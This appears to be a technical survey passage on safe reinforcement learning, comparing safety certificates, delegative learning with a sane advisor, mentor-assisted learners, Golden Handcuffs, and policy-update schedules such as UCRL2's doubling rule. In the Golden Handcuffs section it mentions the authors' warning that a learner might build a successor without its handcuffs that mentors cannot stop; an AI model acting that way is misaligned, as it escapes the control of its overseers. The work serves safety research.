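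The smallest estimated margin for ZO-LBPG was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a slightly unsafe policy would have been hard to detect. The test measured only the average margin of the shifted policies in each update, which could hide individual unsafe ones.

With 256 simulated evaluators per question, each update used about 524,000 judgements, and the whole run used 157 million. No company could collect half a million judgements from people for every small adjustment. In theory, getting within ε of the best reward takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ + d⁵·ε⁻⁷ judgements, where d is the number of parameters, so the number needed rises quickly as ε shrinks. Chen and colleagues stress that the first term doesn't depend on d, but ignoring constants, it is the larger term only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 for eight parameters.

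### What each certificate covers

| | REVEL | SafeAdapt | ZO-LBPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | All runs, up to a fixed length, of the shield with any network | Every network in the box, when it takes its most probable action | The next update; the theorem also covers the shifted policies |
| Meaning of safe | No unsafe state | No unsafe state on the old task | Expected score above the limit |
| Main source of safety knowledge | Worst-case model | Labels for all states and actions | Human judgements |
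| Next certificate | After a round of training | None | Before the next update |

REVEL's certificate does not constrain the network's parameters, but it holds only while the shield is in place. Removing the shield to save computing time would leave the network without a guarantee. A SafeAdapt network can run without a shield because its parameters lie in the certified region.

SafeAdapt could also work in repeated epochs. Every network in the box passes the test required of the original, so the learner could certify a new box around the adapted network and continue from there. REVEL already does this for its linear rules. Repeated certification would help when good policies for the new task lie outside the first box, though each new box would require another verification.

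Conversely, ZO-LBPG could use one set of judgements for several updates. After an update, the margin is still at least half the old lower bound, so the learner could take another step based on that halved bound, provided it also allowed for the change in the gradient. The steps would soon become tiny, and the proof of a lasting minimum margin would no longer apply.

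## Delegative reinforcement learning: fixed intervals with a safety check at every step

REVEL, SafeAdapt and ZO-LBPG all start from a safe policy that the learner can run itself. In delegative reinforcement learning, the safe policy belongs to an advisor, and the learner can let the advisor choose individual actions. The learner doesn't know this policy in advance and has to infer from the advisor's choices which actions are safe. The danger here is falling into a trap rather than exceeding a cost limit.

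### Why a learner can't avoid traps alone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap, a state with no reward that the learner can never leave. In the second, the two actions swap roles. If the learner's first action is b with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so regret in that environment grows in proportion to the length of the run.

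Most regret bounds avoid this problem. Some assume there are no traps, and others assume the learner returns to the start after every episode. A third group compares the learner only with the best policy from the state it has already reached, so a rover at the bottom of a pit has no regret because no policy could do better from there.

A learner that can ask for help may still cause a catastrophe if it asks too rarely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action. A wrong action carries some risk of catastrophe, and the learner never observes this risk. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the chance of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

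The proof divides the inputs, random numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. Each section has its own right action, so asking about one section teaches the learner nothing about the others. The risk of a wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises toward the middle at a limited rate L. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the learner guesses wrongly in about half of them. A wrong action there has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000.

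To ask only rarely, a learner therefore needs a way to apply an answer to other situations. Kosoy's learner does this with a finite list of hypotheses.

### What makes an advisor sane

The learner is given the states, the actions, the reward of each state and a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the environment's transition probabilities and the advisor's policy. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, so the learner effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Normalised regret is the discounted loss multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it between 0 and 1.

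Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that enters a trap, meaning one that lowers the best achievable long-run value as γ approaches 1.
- With probability above ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons.

The first condition allows any mistake the learner can recover from. It also allows harm that does not change later rewards, so an injury to a bystander might not count as a trap.

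A sane advisor can be incompetent. In a bandit problem, which has no traps, an advisor that picks at random among five options is ε-sane for any ε below 0.2. A learner that always delegated to this advisor would be safe but would keep losing the same amount of reward per step, so it has to do better than the advisor to achieve low regret.

### One interval, step by step

The learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/N. It then divides time into intervals of T steps and proceeds as follows.

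1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. For the rest of the interval, it plans to follow a policy that is optimal under that hypothesis.
2. At every step, it looks up the action that this policy recommends. If the advisor might take this action under every remaining hypothesis, the learner takes it.
3. If there is a remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take the action, the learner delegates. The advisor acts, and the learner observes both the action and the next state.
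4. After every step, the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η and rescales the others.
5. If it discards the hypothesis behind its current plan, it takes any action that passes the test in the second step until the interval ends. If no action passes, it delegates.

The known-safe set contains every policy that uses only actions that pass this test. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the real advisor might take any action that passes, and a sane advisor never enters a trap.

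In the two-environment example, the advisor always picks a under the first hypothesis and b under the second. Whichever hypothesis the learner draws, its plan fails the test, so it delegates. If the advisor picks a, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the learner can pick a by itself from then on, so it needs help only once.

Learning takes longer if the advisor rarely takes the best action. Suppose that under one hypothesis, action c is optimal and the advisor takes it a tenth of the time, while under the other, c is a trap and the advisor never takes it. If the first hypothesis is true, the advisor will reveal this by taking c after about ten delegations on average. If the second is true, the learner's only evidence is that c never appears. With η = 0.05 and equal initial beliefs, the learner discards the first hypothesis after 28 delegations without c. But if the first hypothesis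 is true, there is still a 5% chance that c won't appear in 28 delegations, and the learner would then never try c and would lose reward. In other problems, discarding the true hypothesis could lead the learner into a trap.

### Why the plan stays fixed and the check does not

The learner keeps its plan for the whole interval because some plans need time to work. Suppose the reward is ten steps to the left under one hypothesis and ten steps to the right under the other. A learner that drew a new hypothesis at every step would wander back and forth and take 100 steps on average to reach either end. A learner with a fixed plan reaches one end in ten steps and finds out whether the reward is there.

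The safety check, by contrast, always uses the latest beliefs, which reduces the number of delegations but isn't needed for safety. A check based on the beliefs at the start of the interval would be at least as cautious, because a discarded hypothesis never returns and so the known-safe set can only grow. However, the learner could then delegate up to T times to resolve the same uncertainty. In the two-environment example with T = 100, it would delegate 100 times instead of once.

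### Where the exponent of one quarter comes from

Kosoy bounds the normalised regret, averaged over the hypotheses, by a constant times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)·T·log N/η) + (1 − γ)·T·log N·(1/ε + |A|)/η²,

where |A| is the number of actions. Each term has a separate source.

Each time the learner discards hypotheses, the probability that it discards the true one is at most η. The learner discards hypotheses at most N − 1 times, so the total probability of discarding the true one is below ηN.

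When the agent changes plans, the new plan may start in an awkward state left by the previous one. The quantity t̄ measures how much reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. The horizon contains about 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals, so one such mistake per interval gives a total loss of about t̄/T after normalisation.

**Following the wrong plan.** If plans based on the wrong hypothesis earn less, the learner gets information from the rewards about which hypothesis is true. An average loss of g in an interval yields at least 2ηg² units of information. The learner can gain no more than log N units in total, because that is the uncertainty in its initial beliefs. Spread over all the intervals in the horizon, this total limits the average loss to √((1 − γ)·T·log N/(2η)).

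Each delegation also yields information of order ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order log N/(ηε). Each one can spoil an interval because the advisor may choose badly. The proof adds another factor of 1/η because the learner may draw the true hypothesis with probability as low as η.

Longer intervals reduce the second term but increase the last two. A lower η makes the learner less likely to discard the truth but also increases the last two terms. If T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4) and η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), all four terms are of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and no other powers give a better rate. Without the normalisation, the loss is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4). If the horizon is treated as the length of the run, the exponent is 3/4, as in C-UCRL's bound, where it comes from counting only the baseline's data.

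The table shows how these quantities scale if all the constants are set to 1.

| | 1 − γ = 10⁻⁴ | 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, in steps | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Interval length T | 10 | 100 |
| Discard threshold η | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Normalised regret | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total loss | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Delegations | 10 | 100 |

A horizon 10,000 times as long thus requires only ten times as many delegations.

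The constants in the regret bound are large. For any single hypothesis, the bound grows roughly as N^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9, it is about 136·(1 − γ)^(1/4), even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. Normalised regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only for horizons longer than about 345 million steps. A realistic list would have far more than ten hypotheses and so would need an even longer horizon.

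### Why the learner must know its horizon

The algorithm is not anytime, because the designer has to choose T and η for a particular value of γ. Suppose the designer uses the settings for 1 − γ = 10⁻⁴, but the true value is 10⁻⁸. The learner still changes plans every ten steps and discards hypotheses once their probability falls to 0.1. The first two terms of the bound stay near 0.1, when the right settings would bring them down to 0.01. If the designer instead uses the settings for 10⁻⁸ and the true value is 10⁻⁴, the last term rises to 100 and the bound is useless.

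For many learning algorithms, programmers solve this problem by restarting with new settings each time the run doubles in length. This doesn't work well when there are traps. In the first short phase, the learner would use a high η, which carries a substantial risk of discarding the truth. If it then fell into a trap, better settings later couldn't get it out. Longer runs require smaller risks at the beginning, so the learner needs the run's length from the start.

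### Whether such an advisor exists

The assumption about the advisor is the most doubtful. Kosoy (2017) presents an earlier version of the theory in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* and concedes that even a weaker form of this assumption is unrealistic for humans. The weaker form allows for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The advisor needs to be sane only outside these states, but must never take an action that could lead into one.

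The first condition requires the advisor's probability of entering a trap to be exactly zero, which no surgeon or pilot could promise. Even a small probability could have large effects, because the learner treats everything the advisor might do as safe. Suppose the advisor makes one fatal mistake in a million decisions. That action passes the check under the true hypothesis. If it is optimal under a wrong hypothesis and also passes the check under all the others, the learner may take it the first time it follows the plan for that hypothesis. A stricter check could require the advisor's probability of taking the action to exceed ε under every remaining hypothesis. This would still allow the best action, but it can take many observations to distinguish a probability just above ε from one just below it, and the bound on delegations doesn't cover this rule.

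An advisor may also be sane when working alone but not when taking over someone else's plan partway through. For example, an engineer who would never build a nuclear reactor without understanding it might be asked to choose the next action at a reactor that the learner has half built. The theory requires the advisor to be sane in that state too.

Stronger assumptions about the advisor can improve the rate. In a related setting that Kosoy studied earlier, only the advisor sees the rewards, and the optimal action must be the one the advisor is most likely to take. The bound there has an exponent of 2/3 instead of 3/4. The weaker 3/4 bound allows a merely sane advisor, who may take the optimal action only rarely.

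### Whether the result covers only environments without traps

In a comment on the 2017 version, Michael Cohen objected that the result seems to apply only to ergodic environments, in which the learner can get from any state to any other, and so would not cover traps. He pointed to a step in a proof where Kosoy assumes that every state can be reached from the starting state, removing any that can't.

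This step doesn't exclude traps. In the two-environment example, the trap stays in the model because the learner can reach it from the start, even though it can't get back. Removing states the learner could never enter has no effect on its reward.

The objection is partly right about how the proof works. Once the learner takes only actions that preserve long-run value, it can recover from any mistake it still makes, and the rest of the analysis resembles that of an environment without traps. The learner therefore gets all its knowledge of irreversible mistakes from the advisor.

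### An advisor facing a latent catastrophe

The assumption that the advisor is sane is hardest to defend when doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose a disaster has a small chance of happening at every step until someone prevents it. Any delay then lowers the expected long-run value, so a sane advisor must already take the best course of action to prevent it, and hardly needs the learner's help.

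A later version of the theory relaxes this requirement by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor must be as sane as before in safe states, but may lose up to δ of long-run value per step in dangerous ones. If the best policy needs about τ steps to reach safety, and catastrophes are frequent compared with the horizon, the learner's normalised regret is of order δ·τ^(1/4)·(1 − γ)^(−3/4).

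An example with a secret code of n binary digits shows how the learner can outperform its advisor. Entering the right code and confirming it makes the world safe forever, while confirming a wrong code causes the catastrophe. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but can recognise the right code when it appears on the screen. With 40 digits, a random search takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, or roughly a trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 40⁻⁵ per step, or about one in 100 million, the advisor will almost certainly fail. The learner types a candidate code, then delegates to see whether the advisor confirms it.

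However, the comparison favors the learner, because its list contains only a fixed number N of candidate codes, while the advisor searches through all possible codes. The learner's advantage comes largely from this prior knowledge. The guarantee also improves slowly, since the learner's regret in the example is of order n^(−1/4), or about 0.4 for 40 digits if the constants are ignored.

### Irreversible dynamics without a list of hypotheses

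A finite list of hypotheses is impractical for a robot that never sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked whether a learner with a mentor could earn high reward in an irreversible environment, with both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than T. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can, even with infinitely many states.

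They replace the list with an assumption about similarity. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next states differ from those under the mentor's own choice by at most L times the distance between the two states. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually need the same treatment. If there were a sharp medical cutoff at 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart.

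The learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. At each step, it does the following.

1. It predicts the mentor's action from a weighted vote of these policies.
2. It looks for a recorded state within a distance r in which the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
4. With a small fixed probability, it also asks the mentor in order to update the weights of the vote.

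Like Kosoy's algorithm, the learner checks safety at every step, but it does not keep its plan fixed for an interval. It updates the vote only after the random questions.

Let n be the number of dimensions of the state. The learner asks the random questions with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), and r is T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constants and logarithms, the learner makes at most T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions. Each wrong prediction it acts on adds a risk of at most L·r, because the mentor has taken the same action in a nearby state. The total risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks as the run gets longer. A learner that leaves the mentor's path can lose up to one unit of reward at every later step, so multiplying the total risk by T gives a regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions has the same order if the states stay within a bounded region.

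With one dimension, the exponent is again 3/4, and in a run of a million steps the learner asks random questions at 3% of the steps. With ten dimensions, it asks them at 53%, not counting questions about unfamiliar states. Few robots have a state with fewer than ten dimensions, so a mentor would be answering questions much of the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data recorded before the run could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also acknowledge that the learner needs a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

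Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap, but the learner can eventually do far better than the advisor. In the approach this report covers, the mentor may follow any fixed policy from the known class, even an unsafe one, but the theorem guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues also say that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but her theorem has the number of hypotheses in its place.

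They add that with doubling, their learner wouldn't need to be given T. This seems wrong for the risk of catastrophe, for the same reason as in Kosoy's algorithm. A learner that isn't given T takes the same risks in its first hundred steps whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a billion, so its total risk can't shrink as T grows unless those early steps carry no risk.

### Golden Handcuffs: mentors take over in novel situations

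*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner can observe the full state of its environment. The learner considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One or more trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs, can take control.

Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. At every step outside a mentor's turn, it calculates the highest expected value it could achieve. If this value is −1 or lower, it lets a mentor act. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% probability that all future rewards will be −L is enough to trigger this rule.

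To learn from the mentors, the learner also hands control to one of them with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. The chosen mentor stays in charge for a set number of steps that grows with log t. The learner reconsiders its own policy at every step, whereas in Kosoy's algorithm it keeps the same plan for a set time.

#### What the safety theorem covers

Novel events trigger the safety rule because some short programs describe worlds in which everything goes wrong as soon as a certain event happens. Before the event, the learner has no evidence against these programs. Suppose a K-bit program can recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the learner will never cause the event before a mentor has.

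The learner's known-safe set can still expand as events become familiar. If L is a thousand times the required value, the mentors must have caused an event at least 36 times before the learner's own policy can cause it. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so the learner is also held back from useful things that no mentor has done. If a mentor repeatedly causes a disaster, the learner may eventually do so too.

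#### What the regret bound covers

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the regret as of order T^(2/3), up to a slightly larger exponent. This bound applies to the sum of the squared gaps between the learner's expected value and the best mentor's, leaving out mentors whom the learner rarely chooses. For the ordinary sum of the gaps, it implies a bound of order T^(5/6), up to logarithms. They measure each gap from the situation the learner has reached, so a learner in a trap would have no regret if the mentors couldn't escape either. Avoiding traps therefore depends on the safety theorem and on mentors who avoid them.

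These settings require very long runs. With γ = 0.99, the random turns alone put mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth. Safety also requires a large L, which weakens the bound. The bound includes the term 6(L + 1)²·T^(2/3), so with L = 1,000 it guarantees an average squared gap below 1 only after more than 10²⁰ steps. Even if C is zero, L = 1,000 covers only events that a program of fewer than ten bits can recognise.

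No computer can run the exact algorithm, because it has to consider every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, and they call for experiments to test whether any value of L is both safe and useful. They also warn that the learner might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took control might be unable to stop the successor.

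## What a fixed safe set costs and what it saves

Kosoy's learner keeps its plan fixed for an interval but checks safety at every step. Other algorithms keep the known-safe set, the policy, or both fixed for anywhere from one round to the rest of the run.

| Algorithm | What stays fixed | For how long | Where new data come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | Set and policy | (k − 1)h steps in epoch k | The baseline and the learned policies |
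| Safe-LUCB | The safe seed | The first T′ rounds | Random safe actions, later the chosen ones |
| OPLB | Nothing | – | The chosen actions |
| SafeOpt | The set, in effect | Until the data certify a new policy | Policies at the edge and promising ones |
| StageOpt | The set | From the switch to the end | Before the switch, policies at the edge |
| OptPess-LP, DOPE, S-OPS | Set and policy | One episode | The policies the learner runs |
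| ActSafe | Set and policy | One episode | At first, the most uncertain paths |
| SOOPER | Model and new policy | One episode | The new policy, until the prior takes over |
| REVEL | Shield and invariant | One round of training | The shielded network, though its data don't change the worst-case model |
| SafeAdapt | Box of parameters | The whole adaptation | The new task, though its data don't change the box |
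| ZO-LBPG | Policy | One update | Judgements of slightly shifted policies |
| Delegative learning | The plan | T steps | The advisor's actions and the learner's own |

Keeping the safe set fixed reduces certification work, even if the learner changes policies within the set, as StageOpt does after it stops expanding the set. If the learner keeps using one policy, its average cost has time to approach that policy's long-run average.

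The regret bounds of these algorithms don't show how much the schedule matters, because the algorithms also differ in what they assume and observe. The calculations below use simple models to isolate the schedule's effect. They were made for this comparison, except where a paper is cited as the source.

### When only the baseline supplies data

Suppose epoch k has h baseline steps, followed by about h·k^a steps with a certified policy. A larger a makes the epochs grow faster, and C-UCRL has a = 1. Suppose also that only data from the baseline steps count, as in the proof of C-UCRL's T^(3/4) bound.

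1. After K epochs, the baseline has run for hK steps and the certified policies for about hK^(a+1)/(a + 1). The run length T therefore grows as K^(a+1).
2. The amount of baseline data grows in proportion to k, so the confidence widths, and with them the loss per step, shrink as 1/√k.
3. The certified policy loses order h·k^(a−1/2) in epoch k, which adds up to order K^(a+1/2). The baseline phases lose order K.
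4. The larger of the two determines the regret, which grows as T to the power

   max(1, a + 1/2)/(a + 1).

The exponent is 3/4 at a = 1. It is lowest at a = 1/2, where both losses grow in proportion to K and the exponent is 2/3. With a = 0, the learner spends half its time on the baseline, so regret grows in proportion to T. A very large a is nearly as bad because the baseline runs too rarely.

A better exponent gives a clear advantage only in long runs. In the two-option example, with h = 1,000 and only baseline data, C-UCRL's schedule loses about 13,900 units of reward over 496,000 steps, while a schedule with a = 1/2 loses about 14,700. Over 50 million steps, C-UCRL's schedule loses about 404,000 units and the other loses about 348,000.

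Safe-LUCB has the same exponent of 2/3 when the best action has no slack, but its exploration length must be set at the start, which requires knowing T. A learner with repeated epochs can add baseline steps during the run.

This rate doesn't require frequent updates either. If epochs doubled in length and an epoch of n steps included about n^(2/3) baseline steps, regret would still be of order T^(2/3), with only about log₂ T updates. But if h stayed fixed as the epochs doubled, the baseline would run only eight or nine times in half a million steps, and regret would grow almost in proportion to T.

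### When all the data count

Now suppose that every step supplies useful data and the loss per step is c/√n after n steps. A learner that updates continuously loses about 2c√T in total. A learner that updates only when its data have doubled runs for another n steps at a loss of c/√n, so that epoch costs c√n. The sum over all epochs is

(√2 + 1)·c√T ≈ 2.41·c√T,

which is 21 per cent more than with continuous updating. More generally, if the learner waits until its data have grown by a factor q, it loses about (√q + 1)·c√T. For a run of a million steps, the figures are:

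| Data at the next update | Epochs | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as much | 145 | 2.4% |
| Twice as much | 20 | 21% |
| 4 times as much | 10 | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 6 | 108% |

The doubling rule has a well-known precedent in UCRL2, the learner that Zheng and Ratliff extended. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, count each state-action pair separately. UCRL2 keeps its policy until it reaches a state where it has already taken the policy's action as often in the current epoch as in all earlier epochs together. It then computes a new policy. The number of epochs is at most

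SA·log₂(8T/(SA)),

provided that T is at least SA. On an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, that is about 3,800 updates in a million steps. The constant √2 + 1 also appears in their proof, where it accounts for using the counts from the start of the epoch.

UCRL2 has no safety constraint, but a safe learner could use its doubling rule to decide when to update its policy. DOPE solves a linear program before every episode. On its streaming problem, which has 420 combinations of state, action and step, the doubling rule would reduce the number of updates over a million episodes from a million to at most about 7,400. The policies would remain safe because a confidence bound that holds at the start of an epoch still holds at the end. The leading term of the regret bound would rise by about a fifth.

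Changing policies can also reduce reward, so UCRL2's proof adds a loss of up to D for every epoch. D is the diameter of the environment, which is the average time the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. With a diameter of 20, the learner could lose up to 76,000 units of reward over the 3,800 updates on the grid. If a learner changed its policy at every step, this part of the bound would exceed the most reward it could lose. Keeping a policy fixed is therefore useful even when computing a new one takes no time.

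Checking each pair's count separately can make some epochs too long. If 100 pairs have each been visited 90 per cent more, no count has doubled, so the epoch continues. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) therefore adds up the relative increases of all pairs and ends the epoch when the sum exceeds 1. The number of epochs is still of order SA·log T, and the change helps remove a factor of √S from UCRL2's regret bound.

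Learners for continuous problems have no such counts. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (2023) updates the policy when a measure of information gain doubles. Algorithms like SafeOpt could probably use a similar rule, since their theorems already include a measure of how much the data reveal about the unknown function.

### How few updates are enough

Researchers have studied this question mostly without safety limits. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) considers a learner that may change its policy at most N times. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) shows how regret depends on such a budget. For episodes of H steps, a model with d features and B policy changes, its bound is of order

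√(d³H³T) · (1 + T/(dH))^(dH/(2B)).

With d = H = 10 and a million steps, the second factor is 100 for a budget of 100 changes, 2.5 for 500, and 1.4 for 1,330. Regret therefore rises steeply when the budget is too small, but making a large budget even larger reduces regret only slightly.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (2022) reduces the number of updates further, to the order of log log T. In the simple model with a loss of c/√n, a learner can achieve this if T is known in advance, by updating at steps T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) and so on. The loss in each epoch is then at most c√T. For a million steps, the updates come at about steps 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000, which gives five epochs and 2.1 times the loss of continuous updating. The tenfold rule has about the same loss with six epochs, only one more update, and it also works when T is unknown.

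A learner with a limit on policy changes may watch its data all the time and choose the best moment to update. In batch learning, the limit is instead on how many times the learner can look at its data. It can react only at a few checkpoints, often set in advance, but may use several policies between them. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (Xiong, Wang and Yang, 2023) shows that about log K policy changes are enough for regret of order √K over K episodes. For B batches, its bound is of order √K + K/B, so with a million episodes it takes about 1,000 batches to make the second term as small as the first. The limit on policy changes is the better model for a safe learner if proofs are slow but counting visits is quick, while batch learning fits better if, for example, patients report their symptoms once a month.

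Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, study bandit problems where the policy must earn at least a fraction α of what the current production policy earns. Their example is a company testing changes to its website, where updating the policy in near real time puts a heavy load on the infrastructure. Their algorithm, SafePE, meets the reward requirement with only a logarithmic number of updates, and its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

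Zhu and Kveton also show that the choice of policy within an epoch affects how much the learner finds out. Suppose the production policy picks three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.8. If the learner has no information about the rewards, it must give every action at least 80 per cent of its old probability. Companies commonly mix the production policy with uniformly random choices, which here gives at best 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Zhu and Kveton instead give the spare probability to the rarest actions first, giving 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. The lowest probability rises from 0.205 to 0.26, so the learner needs about a fifth fewer steps to get the same number of samples of its rarest action.

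### Bad epochs get longer

A learner can have small total regret and still perform poorly for long periods. It has to retry apparently bad actions now and then to check that they are bad. If it has already tried such an action 1,000 times, the doubling rule may make it repeat the action another 1,000 times, and later 2,000.

Boone and Gaujal (2025) measure this effect in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*. They add up the expected loss over the T steps after the learner drops an optimal policy for one that may take worse actions. The regret of exploration is the highest such loss that keeps recurring late in the run. They prove that this regret grows in proportion to T on a broad class of problems for UCRL2 and other algorithms that use the doubling rule. In a single run of a related algorithm, the periods of poor performance kept getting longer.

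Their replacement, the vanishing multiplicative rule, makes this growth logarithmic and mostly preserves the bounds on total regret. The proof covers environments where every policy keeps visiting every state. It also covers environments where every state is reachable from every other, if the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible.

Boone and Gaujal consider only reward, but the same problem could affect safety. An epoch in UCRL2 can be as long as the whole run before it. If the confidence bounds failed at step 500,000, a safe learner using UCRL2's epoch rule might keep running an unsafe policy until step one million. The theorem allows such a failure with probability at most δ, but an operator may still prefer to limit the length of an epoch to reduce possible damage to the machine.

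### When one expansion has to wait for another

The 21 per cent figure assumes that the learner can collect all the data it needs from the start. Often it can't, because it must use data from one set of policies to certify a second set as safe, and only then can it collect the data it needs to certify a third. Sui and colleagues account for this by comparing StageOpt with the best policy that the learner can reach within a given number of successive expansions of the safe set.

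Suppose that reaching the best policy takes eight expansions and that each requires n steps with policies from the previous one. With equal epochs of n steps, the learner gets there after 8n steps. If each epoch is twice as long as the last, it needs

n + 2n + 4n + … + 128n = 255n

steps. For n = 1,000 that is 255,000 steps instead of 8,000. In the last epoch, the learner has enough data after 1,000 steps but waits another 127,000 before using them.

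Each further expansion roughly doubles the time. Epochs that grow by 10 per cent need only 11.4n steps for eight expansions. But for 500 expansions, about the number in the ActSafe example, they would need more than 10²¹·n steps, while equal epochs would need 500n.

The doubling rule in UCRL2 avoids most of this delay because it counts visits to each pair separately. A newly certified pair has no visits yet, so its count doubles quickly. If n = 1,000 and the learner visits the new pair at every step, it updates after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 visits. This takes 11 updates per expansion, or 88 updates and 8,192 steps for all eight. The learner gets close to the speed of equal epochs even though n isn't known in advance. To save updates, a safe learner should therefore update when the visit count for a particular pair doubles, rather than when the whole run doubles in length.

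SafeOpt avoids the delay altogether by recomputing its set at every step, so it saves no checks.

### Fewer confidence statements

An update is safe only if the confidence bounds hold when it is made, so fewer updates require fewer bounds. Suppose that a learner estimates one mean with Hoeffding's inequality and accepts a total failure probability of 0.05. For M updates, the squared width of each confidence interval is proportional to log(2M/0.05), which is 17.5 for a million updates and 6.7 for twenty. Reducing the number of updates by a factor of 50,000 therefore narrows the interval by only 38 per cent.

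This comparison assumes that the designer fixes the number of samples at each update in advance. If that number is random, the proof has to cover every possible value. With up to a million possible values, the logarithms are 31.3 and 20.5, and the saving in width drops to 19 per cent. This saving almost exactly cancels the 21 per cent that the doubling rule adds to regret.

Even this saving depends on a crude proof that counts each bound's chance of failure separately. The average of 1,001 samples is almost the same as the average of 1,000, so one bound rarely fails without the other. A sharper proof can use one statement, with a slightly wider interval, to cover the whole period in which the number of samples doubles, even if the learner updates at every step. C-UCRL and UCRL2 don't use the saving, since their confidence intervals hold at every step of the run.

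Fixed policies make proofs simpler. Jaksch and colleagues analyse one policy and one set of transition probabilities per epoch, then add up the losses. Zhu and Kveton point out that samples collected under a fixed policy also avoid a statistical problem. A learner that keeps shifting toward the actions that have done well so far can end up with biased averages that are hard to correct.

### Slow checks

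The formulas above leave out the time and resources that certification takes. In REVEL's slowest task, finding a shield took about 85 minutes, so a designer would have to account for that time when choosing a schedule.

Suppose each of the eight expansions needs n steps of data and then a check that lasts v steps, during which the learner gathers nothing useful. Equal epochs take 8(n + v) steps in total. If v is ten times n, that is 88n steps, while doubling epochs take 335n. Equal epochs are still faster by a factor of 3.8, compared with 32 if checks took no time.

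If checks cost money, the best schedule minimises the sum of lost reward and spending on checks. With c = 1, a million steps, and each check priced at 100 units of reward, that sum is about 4,400 units for the doubling rule, 4,000 for the fourfold rule, 4,800 for the tenfold rule and over 16,000 for the 10 per cent rule. REVEL's running times and the practical concerns of Zhu and Kveton both show that updates can take substantial resources, but neither work compares schedules in this way.

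### Certificates that go out of date

All these calculations assume that the environment doesn't change. If a robot's brakes wear out, last month's certificate may be wrong, and a long epoch gives the robot more time to rely on it.

When an action's cost can change, a learner has to discard old data as well as update its safe set more often. Suppose an action had a mean cost of 0.2 for a million samples and then changes to 0.6. After 1,000 new samples, the overall average is still only 0.2004, so a learner that recomputes its safe set at every step from all its data would keep certifying the action for a long time.

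Jaksch and colleagues do this for UCRL2 by restarting it. They allow the environment to change ℓ − 1 times and restart the learner at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The regret is at most

65·ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. In a run of a million steps with three changes, the learner restarts about 250 times, and the last restarts are about 12,000 steps apart.

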